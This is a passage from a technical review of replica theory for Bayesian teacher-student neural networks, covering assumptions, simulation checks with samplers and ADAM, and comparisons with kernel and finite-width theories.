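Cui and colleagues expected the Gaussian conjecture to need corrections once n is of order d². In the later theory, the outputs stay Gaussian, but their covariance K now includes the quadratic and higher parts of the network, which the equivalent linear model treats as noise. Assuming Gaussian outputs is plausible because each output is a sum over many neurons. The assumption would fail for a teacher in which one neuron's readout weight dominates. If that neuron had a tanh(2z) activation, for example, the outputs would cluster near two opposite values.

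Barbier and colleagues tested the hypothesis on a network with d = 300, k = 150 and shifted ReLU neurons, using α = 3 (270,000 samples), Δ = 0.1 and Gaussian weights and readouts. They drew student weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that uses gradients to make large moves, and computed outputs on 50,000 new inputs for each of ten teachers. The theory predicts that the teacher's output λ⁰ is Gaussian with variance K_d = 0.341. The student's output λ is correlated with it, so they subtracted the predictable part and examined

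η = λ − (K/K_d) λ⁰,

which should be Gaussian with variance K_d − K²/K_d. Both histograms matched the predicted curves.

They also tested the two outputs together through the moment-generating function, for which the theory predicts

E[exp(t₀λ⁰ + t₁λ)] = exp[ K_d(t₀² + t₁²)/2 + K t₀t₁ ].

On a 21 × 21 grid of values of t₀ and t₁ between 0 and 1, with 100,000 test inputs, the relative error had a mean of 0.015 and a standard deviation of 0.016. Errors this small rule out large departures from a Gaussian but not small ones. For example, an excess kurtosis of 0.2 in λ⁰ + λ would change the function by only about 1.5% even at t₀ = t₁ = 1, where the test is most sensitive. (Excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are, and is zero for a Gaussian.) A test at a single size also can't show whether the error vanishes as d grows.

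### Small overlaps between different neurons

The derivation drops the off-diagonal overlaps from the cubic and higher terms of K. This is justified for random weights, but the derivation assumes it is also justified for weights drawn from the posterior, which depend on the data. Specifically, it assumes that the largest singular value of the off-diagonal part of the matrix with entries Ω_ij^ℓ vanishes for every ℓ ≥ 3.

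A student neuron that blended two teacher neurons would be a problem, because each overlap could be about 0.7, with a cube of 0.35, and the equations have no order parameter for such a state. An equal blend of all k teacher neurons would not be a problem, since each overlap would be only about 1/√k and the cubes would sum to almost zero.

Simulations are consistent with the theory's use of only diagonal overlaps. Barbier and colleagues started a sampler at the teacher's weights, with ReLU neurons, d = 200 and k = 100, and tracked the overlaps R₁ to R₅, which include all pairs of neurons. At α = 1 with equal readouts, R₃, R₄ and R₅ fell to zero while R₂ settled at its predicted value. At α = 3 with Gaussian readouts, the higher overlaps stayed above zero and agreed with the values E_v[v²Q(v)^ℓ] that the theory computes from diagonal overlaps.

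Nguyen and Barbier prove part of the assumption for equal readouts. They show that the squared overlap between teacher neuron i and any student neuron j ≠ i is on average at most of order 1/d. Their proof relies on the neurons being interchangeable, and they write that readouts of different strengths would require new ideas. They take the weight vectors within each network to be orthonormal, so the squared overlaps of one teacher neuron with all the student neurons add up to at most 1. Because the neurons are interchangeable, the k − 1 squared overlaps with j ≠ i have the same average, which is therefore at most 1/(k − 1).

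However, a bound on the average square is weaker than the cubic terms require. If each teacher neuron had an overlap of 1 with one differently numbered student neuron and 0 with the rest, the average square would still be only 1/(k − 1), but the cubes would contribute a term of order one to K. Renumbering the neurons removes this example, but a complete proof would also have to rule out several large overlaps for the same neuron.

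### One overlap for all neurons with the same readout

The theory can use a single value Q(v) only if the diagonal overlaps of all neurons with readout v concentrate around it. General results on concentration in Bayes-optimal learning support this, but Nguyen and Barbier list it as an assumption, taking the variance of each neuron's overlap to be of order 1/d without proof.

Interchangeable neurons have the same average overlap, but that alone does not give them the same overlap in a typical sample. Half of them might specialise while the other half do not. For activations with μ₂ = 0, the free entropy itself speaks against this. Take equal readouts and Gaussian weights, and suppose that a fraction p of the neurons have overlap Q and the others have none. Up to a constant, the free entropy is

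f(p) = −½ ln[Δ + g(1) − p g(Q)] + p (γ/2α)[Q + ln(1 − Q)].

The number of ways to choose the specialised neurons adds at most k ln 2 to ln Z, which is negligible compared with d². For fixed Q, f(p) is convex, so its maximum is at p = 0 or p = 1. Therefore either nearly all the neurons specialise or nearly none do, and allowing for mixtures would not change the prediction. Barbier and colleagues noted in May 2025 that a vanishing fraction of neurons might still be exceptions.

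The overlap does not concentrate at the transition. In the earlier erf(2z) example, the universal and specialised solutions have equal free entropies at α ≈ 1.61, so the overlap can be either 0 or 0.86.

### Matching one moment of the quadratic matrix

When μ₂ ≠ 0, the theory also relies on replacing the true distribution of the replicas' quadratic matrices with the tilted one. The tilted distribution is correct at both extremes, with the matrices independent when Q = 0 and coinciding as Q approaches 1. In between, it reproduces the average of Tr(SᵃSᵇ) but may get other averages wrong.

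When readouts differ in strength, for example, the neurons with strong readouts may have specialised while those with weak readouts have not. The student then estimates the strong neurons' contribution to S well and the weak neurons' contribution poorly, but the substitute treats S as a single matrix known to an intermediate accuracy. Barbier and colleagues write down a refined version with a separate matrix for each readout value, but it leads to an integral that lacks the rotational symmetry their method needs, and they know of no solution. With equal readouts there is only one group of neurons, so this refinement would change nothing.

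The substitution also assumes that the weight distribution affects S only through the neuron overlaps, which lets the theory use Gaussian matrices even when the weights are ±1. The resulting formula passes a check at large α, where the information per weight it predicts tends to ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, the amount that a weight of ±1 holds.

### The conflict for quadratic activations

In 2025 Xu, Maillard, Zdeborová and Krzakala rigorously analysed networks with one hidden layer, a quadratic activation and Gaussian weights. Their equations match the universal solution at every α and γ, as the problem's rotational symmetry requires. The replica equations, however, seem to favour Q > 0 when γ is below about 1.

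The free entropies differ by at most about 1% because the formula changes very little with Q. Barbier and colleagues do not rule out numerical error as the cause of the conflict, since the matrix-denoising function ι is hard to evaluate accurately, especially at small γ. For γ above about 1, their numerical solution correctly gives Q = 0.

Expanding the free entropy for small Q suggests that the equations themselves are responsible. Take equal readouts. For small x, mmse_S(x) ≈ 1 − x, so the matching condition gives τ ≈ Q². Relative to the universal solution, a small overlap changes the free entropy by

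(Q²/4α) · [ 1 − mmse_S(R̂₂) − γ ].

Here 1 − mmse_S(R̂₂) is the share of S that the student has learned in the universal solution. This share is at most 1, so if γ ≥ 1 the bracket is never positive and a small overlap brings no gain. If γ < 1, the bracket becomes positive once the share exceeds γ, and the equations then select a solution with Q > 0. For σ(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, γ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, this happens at or before α ≈ 0.3.

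The expansion reproduces the boundary near γ = 1 that Barbier and colleagues found numerically, so the spurious overlap is more likely to come from moment matching than from numerical error. For this activation, the spurious overlap also increases R₂, which makes the predicted error too low. The same Q² term appears for ReLU with equal readouts, where the higher parts of the activation enter only at order Q⁴. Small overlaps that the theory predicts for ReLU at γ < 1 may therefore also be spurious.

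### Where the formula may be exact

In May 2025, when Barbier and colleagues still presented their formula as an approximation, they gave a reason to doubt that simpler methods could be exact. In most solvable models of this kind, the weights in any small group are nearly independent of one another under the posterior, so problems with a single unknown weight describe the whole system. The integral over rotations suggests that this independence breaks down when the student learns S as a matrix.

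The final paper of 2025 makes a stronger claim for cases without a matrix integral. The remaining assumptions in those cases are Gaussian outputs, small off-diagonal overlaps and concentration, and Barbier and colleagues believe all three are exact.

| Network | Matrix learned without its factors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, μ₂ = 0 | none | conjectured exact, with a partial proof |
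| One hidden layer, μ₂ ≠ 0 | S | open; conflict for quadratic activations at γ < 1 |
| Two hidden layers, μ₀ = μ₂ = 0, μ₁ ≠ 0 | W⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾ | open |
| Any number of hidden layers, μ₀ = μ₁ = μ₂ = 0 | none | believed exact |

The partial proof covers networks with one hidden layer and a special case of the activation. Barbier and colleagues say it could lead to a full proof for μ₂ = 0.

With two hidden layers and an activation such as tanh, the student can partly learn the product W⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾ without learning either factor. The theory handles this product as it does S, by matching one moment and solving a denoising problem, here for a rectangular matrix. It also assumes that the weighted sums entering the second layer are jointly Gaussian across replicas. For three or more layers, Barbier and colleagues avoid such products by requiring μ₁ = 0 as well. To meet this condition, they subtract the linear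 part from tanh(2z), which gives an activation that practitioners do not use. The claim of exactness therefore does not cover ReLU at any depth or ordinary tanh with more than one hidden layer.

### A student with the wrong prior

Every formula so far assumes that the student knows the architecture, the noise level and the distribution of the weights. If the student's assumptions were wrong, the theory would need extra order parameters, as in linear regression, and replica symmetry might fail. Barbier and colleagues expect the theory to extend without major changes to a teacher with different layer widths, or to a student trained by minimising its error, but they have not worked out either case.

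Barbier and colleagues conclude that, for large k, readouts that the student draws from the correct distribution and keeps fixed are as good as the teacher's own. The order of the hidden neurons is arbitrary, so the student can pair its largest readout with the teacher's largest, and so on down the list. When k is large, the two sorted lists nearly coincide.

Assuming the wrong distribution for the inner weights can substantially increase the error. An example is the earlier case of erf(2z) with equal readouts, γ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, when the teacher's inner weights are ±1. In the universal solution the error stays at 0.131, so each label supplies ½ ln(1 + 0.131/0.1) ≈ 0.42 nats of information about the teacher. At d = 200 and k = 100, the 20,000 weights contain about 13,900 nats in total, which about 33,000 labels would supply. A student whose prior restricts the weights to ±1 must therefore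 leave the universal solution by α ≈ 0.83.

Suppose the teacher's weights are ±1 but the student uses a Gaussian prior. Neither the Gaussian inputs nor the prior has a preferred direction, so the student's performance depends on the teacher only through the lengths of its weight vectors and the angles between them. For large d, these lengths and angles are nearly the same for ±1 and Gaussian weights. The student should therefore perform about as well as on a Gaussian teacher, for which the specialisation transition comes at α ≈ 1.61, roughly twice the data needed with the correct prior.

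Below the transition, the choice of prior should matter little because the universal solution does not depend on it. Barbier and colleagues saw this in simulations, where a sampler that wrongly assumed Gaussian weights for a ±1 teacher stalled in the same universal state as a sampler with a Gaussian teacher.

### Correlated inputs

Real inputs have correlated coordinates. If the inputs are Gaussian with covariance matrix C, one can write x = C^{1/2}x̃, where x̃ has independent coordinates, and absorb C^{1/2} into the first layer. The effective weights within each neuron are then correlated, but those of different neurons remain independent.

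For activations with μ₂ = 0, only one ingredient of the theory changes. Let ρ_C(s) be the density of the eigenvalues of C, scaled so that their average is one. For Gaussian weights, the one-weight free entropy becomes

ψ(x) = ½ ∫ [ xs − ln(1 + xs) ] ρ_C(s) ds,

and the equation for the overlap becomes

Q = ∫ [ Q̂s² / (1 + Q̂s) ] ρ_C(s) ds.

If every eigenvalue is 1, this reduces to Q = Q̂/(1 + Q̂), as before. If instead half the eigenvalues are 2 and half are 0, the inputs occupy only half of the directions, so only half of each neuron's weights affect the labels. The equation becomes Q/(1 − Q) = 2Q̂, which has the same effect as doubling the data. For erf(2z), the specialisation transition moves from α ≈ 1.61 to α ≈ 0.8.

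Barbier and colleagues computed the error for tanh(2z) and inputs with varying degrees of correlation. The optimal error was lower for more structured inputs, and it quickly approached the value for independent coordinates as the structure weakened.

For activations with μ₂ ≠ 0, the problem is open even with Gaussian inputs, because the student would have to denoise C^{1/2}SC^{1/2} instead of S. This matrix has preferred directions, so the spherical integral no longer applies.

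### Images as inputs

If the outputs are Gaussian, only the covariance of the inputs should matter, so the formula should hold for many non-Gaussian inputs. Barbier and colleagues checked this with artificial inputs produced by a random layer of ReLU neurons, and with MNIST images of handwritten digits. They reduced the images to 12 × 12 pixels, so d = 144, and shifted and scaled them to have mean zero and an average variance of one per pixel. With 60,000 training images, α could go up to 2.9. The labels came from a random teacher with 72 neurons and activation tanh(2z), so the experiment tested realistic inputs but not digit recognition.

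The measured errors agreed with the formula except on MNIST at small α. Barbier and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a few eigenvalues of the image covariance that are much larger than the others. The theory depends only on the density of eigenvalues, which a few outliers do not affect in the limit.

If one of the 144 eigenvalues were a hypothetical outlier of 48, that direction would account for a third of the total variance but only 0.7% of the spectrum. Because it would contribute to every neuron's weighted sum, two unrelated neurons would typically have an overlap of about 1/3, compared with 1/12 for independent coordinates, and the theory could no longer neglect the cubic off-diagonal terms. A student can learn how the labels depend on a few dominant directions from far fewer than d² samples, which may be why the mismatch appears at small α.

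## Checks against sampling and training

Barbier and colleagues tested their theory on small networks with one, two and three hidden layers by sampling student weights from the posterior and comparing their error with the prediction. They also trained students with ADAM, a widely used form of gradient descent. The errors agree closely with the predictions when the samplers start at the teacher's weights. Samplers that start from random weights usually stall at an error well above the optimum, and the equations can often predict this higher error too.

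### Two samplers and two starting points

Both samplers change the weights step by step, so that after enough steps the weights follow the posterior. For weights of ±1, Barbier and colleagues used Metropolis–Hastings sampling. It proposes a small random change, such as flipping the sign of one weight, and accepts it with probability

min(1, P(θ′ | D)/P(θ | D)).

Suppose Δ = 1.25 and a flip raises the sum of squared training errors by 5. The ratio is exp[−5/(2 × 1.25)] = e⁻², so the sampler accepts 14% of such flips.

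Gaussian weights vary continuously, which allows larger moves. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which also supplied the tests of Gaussian outputs and the MNIST comparison, treats U(θ) = −ln P(θ | D) as the potential energy of a particle at position θ. It gives the particle a random momentum p and follows its motion in small "leapfrog" steps of length h:

p ← p − (h/2)∇U(θ), θ ← θ + hp, p ← p − (h/2)∇U(θ).

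After several steps, the sampler accepts the new weights with probability min(1, exp(H_old − H_new)), where H = U + ‖p‖²/2 is the total energy. Exact motion would conserve H, so the sampler accepts most proposals even when they are far from the old weights. Some experiments used 10 leapfrog steps per move, and others used a version that sets the number automatically, up to 255. The tests are small because every leapfrog step needs a gradient over the whole training set, which has 200,000 samples at d = 200 and α = 5.

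A chain started from random weights uses only the data, as a real learner would. Sampling can also validly start at the teacher's weights, which a real learner would not know. By the Nishimori identity, the teacher is itself a posterior sample, so on average over data sets a chain that starts there follows the posterior from its first step. However, half the Gibbs error equals the optimal error only if the sampled weights are independent of the teacher's, given the data. A chain started at the teacher does not meet this condition at first, so the measured error starts at zero and rises until it levels off.

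If the error of a chain started at the teacher levels off at the value of the specialised solution, then a region around the teacher has the predicted error, and the chain stayed there throughout the run. The region may still hold a negligible share of the posterior probability, as in the earlier erf(2z) example for α between 1.48 and 1.61. Locating the transition α_sp requires comparing the probabilities of the two regions, and a chain that stays in one gives no information about the other. Starting at the teacher also doesn't show whether any training method would find the region.

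### One hidden layer, starting at the teacher

The main tests used d = 200, k = 100, Δ = 0.1 and Gaussian inner weights, with either ReLU or tanh(2z) neurons. The readouts were all equal, took the four values ±3/√5 and ±1/√5, or followed a Gaussian distribution. For each setting, Barbier and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for 5,000 to 8,000 steps on 12 teachers with separate training sets, and measured the error on 100,000 new inputs.

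The errors followed the specialised solution closely, even at values of α where the universal solution has the higher free entropy. In these runs the student was given the teacher's readouts. Barbier and colleagues repeated the Gaussian case with a student that had to learn the readouts, and the errors still agreed with the theory.

They also compared the overlaps, which is a stricter test because different overlap profiles can produce the same error. With tanh(2z) and four readout values, the neurons with strong readouts aligned first and the others aligned only at larger α, as predicted. With ReLU and Gaussian readouts, they grouped the neurons by readout, and the average overlap in each group matched the predicted function Q(v).

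For weights of ±1, the tests used d = 150, k = 75, Δ = 1.25, equal readouts and three polynomial activations, with 16 data sets per point. The activation (z³ − 3z)/√6 is a particularly clean test because it has no linear or quadratic part. A student that has not specialised can therefore learn nothing, and its error equals the teacher's full output variance of 1. Any lower error must come from aligned neurons. The purely quadratic activation (z² − 1)/√2 tests whether discrete weights allow specialisation where Gaussian weights do not. Metropolis–Hastings chains that started at the teacher agreed well with the theory.

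One small mismatch appeared with an activation that combines quadratic and cubic terms, Gaussian weights and α = 1, where the overlap R₂ of the quadratic matrices settled about 1% away from its predicted value. Barbier and colleagues could not tell whether this came from the finite size of the network or from something missing in the theory. The approximate step of matching one moment is a plausible cause, since μ₂ ≠ 0 here.

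The evidence for one hidden layer is good. It covers two weight distributions, several activations and three kinds of readouts, and it includes overlaps as well as errors. The main gap is that nearly all of these tests used width k = d/2, so they provide little evidence about whether the theory has the right dependence on γ.

### Two hidden layers, starting at the teacher

With two hidden layers of tanh neurons, the theory requires three overlaps: Q₁ for the first layer, Q₂ for the second, and Q₂:₁ for the product W⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾. A neuron in the first layer influences the output through every neuron in the second. To leading order, the strength of this influence is an entry of the vector W⁽²⁾ᵀv/√k₂, whose entries Barbier and colleagues call the effective readouts. Each entry is a sum of many random terms, so the effective readouts are Gaussian even when the actual readouts v are all equal.

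Divide tanh(2z) by 0.797, so that its mean square is one, and let u be a standard Gaussian effective readout. The covariance between the outputs of teacher and student is then

K = μ₁⁴ + μ₁² E_u[u² g(Q₁(u))] + E_v[ v² g( μ₁²Q₂:₁(v) + E_u[Q₂(v,u) g(Q₁(u))] ) ].

The first term is the linear part of the whole network. The second is the non-linear part of the first layer, which reaches the output through the linear part of the second layer. The last is the non-linear part of the second layer. In that term Q₂ is multiplied by g(Q₁), so knowing the second layer's weights doesn't help until the first layer has started to specialise. The equations therefore predict that learning proceeds from the input towards the output.

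With μ₁² = 0.838, a student that recovers only the linear part has K = 0.702 and an error of 0.298. If it also recovered the first layer perfectly but learned nothing more about the second, its error would be 0.162.

The tests used Δ = 0.2, d = 200 and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, which gives 30,000 inner weights. Barbier and colleagues started Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at the teacher's weights, ran it for 7,000 to 25,000 steps and averaged over 20 data sets. The errors agreed with the theory for both equal and Gaussian readouts. The overlaps of the second layer and of the product matrix jump together at α ≈ 2.8 with equal readouts, and change more smoothly with Gaussian ones.

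The overlap profiles are more convincing than the error curves. With equal readouts, the theory predicts that the first layer's overlaps grow with the size of the effective readout, and that the second layer's overlaps vary with the neuron a weight comes from but not with the neuron it leads to. The samples showed both patterns. With Gaussian readouts, Q₂ depends on two numbers, so Barbier and colleagues mapped it as a grid at α = 1.75, 2.75 and 3.75, averaging over 100 data sets. Specialisation began among weights whose readout and effective readout were both large, and spread from there as α increased. Apart from finite-size fluctuations, the measured maps showed the predicted patterns.

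The theory has no parameters to fit, so its agreement with whole functions is substantial evidence that it uses the right overlaps. But the tests cover only one activation and one pair of widths, and they are not precise enough to show that the theory treats the product matrix exactly.

### Three hidden layers

For three hidden layers, Barbier and colleagues used tanh(2z) without its linear part, scaled to have variance one. If Q_l is the overlap between the teacher's and the student's weights in layer l, the covariance of their outputs is

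K = E_v[ v² g( Q₃(v) g( Q₂ g(Q₁) ) ) ].

Because g is nested, imperfect overlaps reduce K much more in deeper networks. If the student's overlap with the teacher is 0.9 in every layer, K is about 0.6 of the teacher's variance with one hidden layer, about 0.13 with two, and about 0.001 with three. A student of a deep teacher therefore improves almost not at all until it matches every layer very accurately, which is why the equations predict a single abrupt transition for all layers together. They also predict that deeper teachers need more samples per layer, and that after the transition the overlap is highest in the first layer and lowest in the last.

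The simulations had layers as wide as the input and used nine data sets per point. Most were at d = 50, where a network with three hidden layers has 7,550 weights. Barbier and colleagues had to use d = 30 for two of the three-layer points because at larger sizes the sampler stayed stuck at the teacher's weights. A stuck sampler gives an error of zero whatever the true value is, so those larger runs would not have tested the equations.

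The simulation points agree with the theoretical curves, but this is weak evidence. The theory assumes that chance overlaps between unrelated neurons are negligible, but at d = 30 they are typically 0.18, compared with 0.07 at d = 200. For four and five layers, there are only theoretical curves. A better reason to trust the formula for deep networks is that an activation without a linear or quadratic part requires no matrix integral, so the approximate step of matching one moment drops out.

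### Random starts with one hidden layer

When Hamiltonian Monte Carlo starts from random weights, the error falls quickly, then almost stops falling at the universal value. Barbier and colleagues saw this for ReLU with four readout values at α = 3, and for tanh(2z) with equal readouts at α = 2.5. In both cases the specialised solution is the better one. Smaller networks eventually left the plateau and moved towards the specialised error, while larger ones stayed on it for much longer. The slow escape of the smaller networks suggests that the specialised region holds more of the posterior probability.

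Two sets of experiments, both with k = d/2, measured how the escape time grows with d. The first used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Δ = 0.1, α = 1 and the activation (z² − 1)/√2 + (z³ − 3z)/6. The escape time was the number of steps until R₂ passed a threshold between its universal and specialised values, which are 0.868 and 0.948 for readouts of ±1. The second used ADAM on ReLU networks with α = 5 and Δ = 0.0001. Here the escape time was the number of weight updates until the error fell below a threshold just under the universal value of 0.0122, with the fastest batch size chosen for each d.

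They then fitted the times with an exponential, exp(ad + b), and with a power law, ad^b. The table gives the misfit χ² at the middle of three thresholds. A smaller χ² means a better fit.

| Readouts | ADAM, exponential | ADAM, power law | Monte Carlo, exponential | Monte Carlo, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all equal | 9.0 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 7.3 |
| +1 or −1 | 6.8 | 17.4 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| uniform | 1.4 | 8.6 | not tested | not tested |
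| Gaussian | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

For both kinds of discrete readouts, the exponential fits better than the power law at every threshold and with both algorithms. With Gaussian readouts, the two fits are about equally good for Monte Carlo. For ADAM, the exponential fits better in the table, but this means little because the power law fits better at the other two thresholds. Barbier and colleagues call the Gaussian case inconclusive. Even for discrete readouts, the fits make exponential growth likely but do not prove it, because they cover only small networks, where a slow exponential and a steep power law can look alike.

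An escape time that grows like exp(cd) is shorter than one might expect for a network with about d² weights. It would be consistent with student neurons, each with d weights, aligning a few at a time instead of all at once.

For networks with weights of ±1, Barbier and colleagues ran Metropolis–Hastings from random weights on ReLU networks with d = 150 and on networks with ELU, a smoother relative of ReLU. Over part of the range of α, the sampler got stuck in a glassy state with an error above the universal one. In this regime, the Nishimori identity fails and no solution of the equations matches the sampler's error, so the equations do not predict the final error of every algorithm. In January 2025, Barbier and colleagues had already reported that this sampler failed to find the specialised solution from a random start.

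### An efficient algorithm for the universal solution

The GAMP-RIE algorithm does reach the universal error without getting stuck. It combines generalised approximate message passing with a rotationally invariant estimator, which removes noise from a matrix. Maillard and colleagues designed the algorithm for quadratic activations, and Barbier and colleagues extended it to general ones.

It first estimates the linear part of the teacher by ridge regression and subtracts it from the labels. What remains is approximately

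ȳᵢ ≈ (μ₂/2d) Tr[S(xᵢxᵢᵀ − I)] + √(Δ + g(1)) zᵢ.

This is a linear regression problem in which the unknown is the quadratic matrix S and the higher-order parts of the teacher again count as noise. Message passing combines the n labels into a noisy version of S. The matrix estimator then keeps the eigenvectors of that noisy matrix and adjusts its eigenvalues. The algorithm repeats these two steps until the estimate converges, then predicts new labels using only the linear and quadratic parts.

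The algorithm cannot specialise, however much data it has, because it never estimates the weights of individual neurons. In the limit of large d, its final error satisfies the same equations as the solution with Q(v) = 0. These had a single solution in every case that Barbier and colleagues tested, so the algorithm's error is the universal one. Simulations with Gaussian and ±1 weights confirmed this, including at values of α where Metropolis–Hastings got stuck. The weight distribution makes no difference because the algorithm uses only the eigenvalue distribution of S. For tanh, μ₂ = 0, so there is no quadratic part to estimate and only the linear regression remains.

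This error can be far larger than the optimum. In the ReLU example with α = 5, Δ = 0.0001 and equal readouts, the universal error is 0.0122 and the Bayes-optimal error is 0.000011, about 1,100 times smaller. In May 2025, Barbier and colleagues left open whether any algorithm with running time polynomial in d can do better than GAMP-RIE for such teachers. They later judged that building the discrete distribution of ±1 weights into the matrix estimator was unlikely to help, because removing noise from a matrix with discrete entries seems to be hard in itself.

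### Training with ADAM

ADAM reduces the training error by gradient descent, with a separate step size for each weight based on running averages of past gradients. Barbier and colleagues used it to train students with the same architecture as the teacher, at α = 5 and Δ = 0.0001, without a penalty on large weights. The teacher's readouts were all equal, but the students had to learn theirs. ADAM returns a single network, so its error is not halved.

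With ReLU, the error stalled at about 0.024, twice the universal value. A single Monte Carlo sample in the metastable universal state has the same error. The plateau became longer as d increased, and runs that left it came close to the specialised error. Barbier and colleagues suggest that ADAM effectively samples from the posterior restricted to the metastable state.

With tanh(2z), however, ADAM stalled near the universal error of 0.103, whereas a single Monte Carlo sample has an error of 0.206. The proposed explanation for the difference is that tanh(2z) has no quadratic part. Before specialisation, a tanh student can therefore learn only a linear function. For that task, minimising the training error matches the posterior mean, as ridge regression does in the linear-sample regime.

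The size of the weights may be a more concrete reason. A posterior sample must have weights of the size the prior prescribes, so its non-linear part is as large as the teacher's but unrelated to it, which adds a second 0.103 to the error. ADAM has no such constraint, so it could make a tanh network almost linear by shrinking the inner weights and enlarging the readouts. The same rescaling does not change the function a ReLU network computes, since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for positive c. In any case, the tanh result shows that ADAM does not behave like a posterior sampler in general, and a matching error is only indirect evidence that it does for ReLU.

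With equal readouts fixed at the teacher's values, ReLU students specialised after roughly 10,000 to 100,000 updates. Students that had to learn the readouts needed at least ten times as many updates, although their final error could be lower. Barbier and colleagues had pointed out in May 2025 that fixed and learned readouts are equivalent only once learning is complete.

### Averaging samples and widening the student

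The factor of two for a single sample is a special case of a simple rule. Suppose that a student averages the outputs of s independent posterior samples. The mean square of this average is [K_d + (s − 1)K]/s, because each sample has variance K_d and each pair has covariance K. Its covariance with the teacher's output is K. The error is therefore

K_d − 2K + [K_d + (s − 1)K]/s = [(s + 1)/s] · (K_d − K).

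Averaging two samples gives 1.5 times the error of the posterior mean, and averaging five gives 1.2 times. If the samples come from the metastable universal state, K_d − K is the universal error, and averaging can reduce the error only to that value.

Barbier and colleagues checked the rule with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a ReLU network with d = 200, k = 100, α = 4 and Δ = 0.03. The plateaus for averages of several samples matched the predicted heights.

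They then used ADAM to train students wider than the teacher on the same problem. A student with 500 hidden neurons, five times as many as the teacher, reached about the error predicted for an average of five samples. This makes sense because the average of five networks with 100 hidden neurons each is a network with 500. ADAM may be finding five different sets of weights and averaging them through the readouts, though this can't be concluded from the errors alone.

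The wide student has 100,500 parameters, far more than the teacher's 20,100 but fewer than the 160,000 training samples, so its advantage does not depend on having more parameters than data. Extra width can close most of the factor-of-two gap above the universal error, but it did not help the students reach the specialised solution in a reasonable time.

### Random starts with two hidden layers

With two hidden layers, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gets further before it stalls. Barbier and colleagues used tanh neurons, equal readouts, Δ = 0.2 and α = 4, for which the universal error is 0.298. The sampler's error fell below this value and levelled off at about 0.2. The measured overlaps showed that the first layer had specialised while the second had not. The equations have a metastable solution with this same pattern and the same error. The sampler continued towards full specialisation only at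 a small size, d = 50.

Barbier and colleagues attribute the difference to the effective readouts, which vary in size. As a result, some first-layer neurons affect the output much more strongly than others and are easier to recover. This fits the results for one hidden layer, where Gaussian readouts were the only case without clear evidence of an exponential escape time.

By contrast, ADAM stalled at the universal error as d increased on the same architecture with Δ = 0.0001, and did not reach the state in which the first layer has specialised. Barbier and colleagues do not know why this happens.

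## How the predictions compare with other theories of overparametrised networks

The replica-symmetric equations describe student networks that learn from a random teacher with the same architecture. Most other theories of wide Bayesian networks start from a fixed data set, such as a few hundred labelled photographs, and compute what a network with random prior weights would predict after being trained on it. If the labels come from a random teacher, both kinds of theory apply, and they give the same error for linearly many samples.

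### The infinite-width limit

Take n fixed training inputs and let the hidden layers become infinitely wide. Under the prior, a network's outputs on these inputs are then jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and their n × n covariance matrix is the kernel. The calculation starts from C = XXᵀ/d, where the rows of X are the inputs. Each hidden layer transforms a covariance matrix K into Θ(K), with entries

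Θ(K)_ij = E[σ(h_i)σ(h_j)],

where h_i and h_j are Gaussian numbers whose variances and covariance are the corresponding entries of K. After L layers, the kernel is Θᴸ(C), which means Θ applied L times.

Let b(x) list the kernel values between a new input x and the training inputs, and let b₀(x) be the kernel value of x with itself. The posterior prediction for x is Gaussian with mean and variance

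m(x) = b(x)ᵀ [Θᴸ(C) + ΔI]⁻¹ y,

s²(x) = b₀(x) − b(x)ᵀ [Θᴸ(C) + ΔI]⁻¹ b(x).

The mean is kernel regression with penalty Δ, and the labels y do not affect the kernel.

The Bayes-optimal equations for quadratically many samples lead to the same conclusion when the layer is very wide. For activations with μ₂ = 0, the width enters the equation for the overlap Q only through α/γ = n/(kd), the number of samples per inner weight. In the earlier erf(2z) example with equal readouts, the specialisation transition is at about 3.2 samples per weight. For d = 200, this is 64,000 samples when k = 100 and 64 million when k = 100,000. An infinitely wide student therefore never has enough data to specialise and stays in the universal solution.

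For ReLU, the universal solution also includes part of the quadratic matrix S. If the layer is wide and the readouts average to zero, S behaves like a matrix with independent Gaussian entries, which is what kernel regression effectively assumes. The wide-layer errors found earlier for ReLU, such as 0.050 at α = 1, should therefore equal those of kernel regression with the matching kernel. At finite width, the eigenvalues of S have extra structure that the Bayes-optimal student can use but kernel regression cannot.

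Adding more random features does not make up for keeping them fixed. Barbier and colleagues trained only the readout weights of a layer of 33,750 random neurons on data from teachers with d = 150 and k = 75. This gave the model about three times as many trainable parameters as the teacher has. For both ReLU and tanh(2z) activations, its error stayed above that of a specialised Bayesian network.

### Finite width rescales the kernel

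If a layer has only k neurons, its kernel is itself random. Deep linear networks, where σ(z) = z, show how this affects learning. Once the layer below is fixed, each neuron's n outputs form a Gaussian vector h with some covariance K, and different neurons are independent. The average of hhᵀ over the k neurons is then a sample covariance matrix, and its distribution is the Wishart distribution. Along any fixed direction u it has a simple property:

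uᵀ (average of hhᵀ) u = q · uᵀKu,

where kq follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. The random matrix therefore affects the output through a single random number q per layer, with mean 1 and variance 2/k.

For large k, the probability of a given q falls off as exp[−(k/2)(q − 1 − ln q)]. With k = 200, the standard deviation of q is 0.1, and q = 2 has a probability of order e⁻³¹. Such values can still become typical under the posterior when n is comparable to k, because the n samples contribute an exponent of order n, which can outweigh the prior.

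Qianyi Li and Haim Sompolinsky (2021) developed this theory for deep linear networks by integrating out the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output. Later work showed that it follows from an exact formula for deep linear networks of any finite size, as Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) recount in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*. The effect of finite width is to replace the kernel by the renormalised kernel

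K_R = q₁q₂ … q_L · Θᴸ(C).

If all layers have width k, the values of q_l minimise

S(q) = Σ_l (q_l − ln q_l) + (1/k) ln det[I + K_R/Δ] + (1/k) yᵀ[ΔI + K_R]⁻¹y.

The first sum penalises values that are unlikely under the prior. The other two terms measure how well Gaussian outputs with covariance K_R fit the labels. The predictions then follow from the infinite-width formulas, with the rescaled kernel replacing the original.

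The equation for q is simple when the labels have no noise and the kernel is invertible. Define s = yᵀ[Θᴸ(C)]⁻¹y/n, which equals 1 when the labels are about as large as the prior expects. Every layer then has the same value q, with

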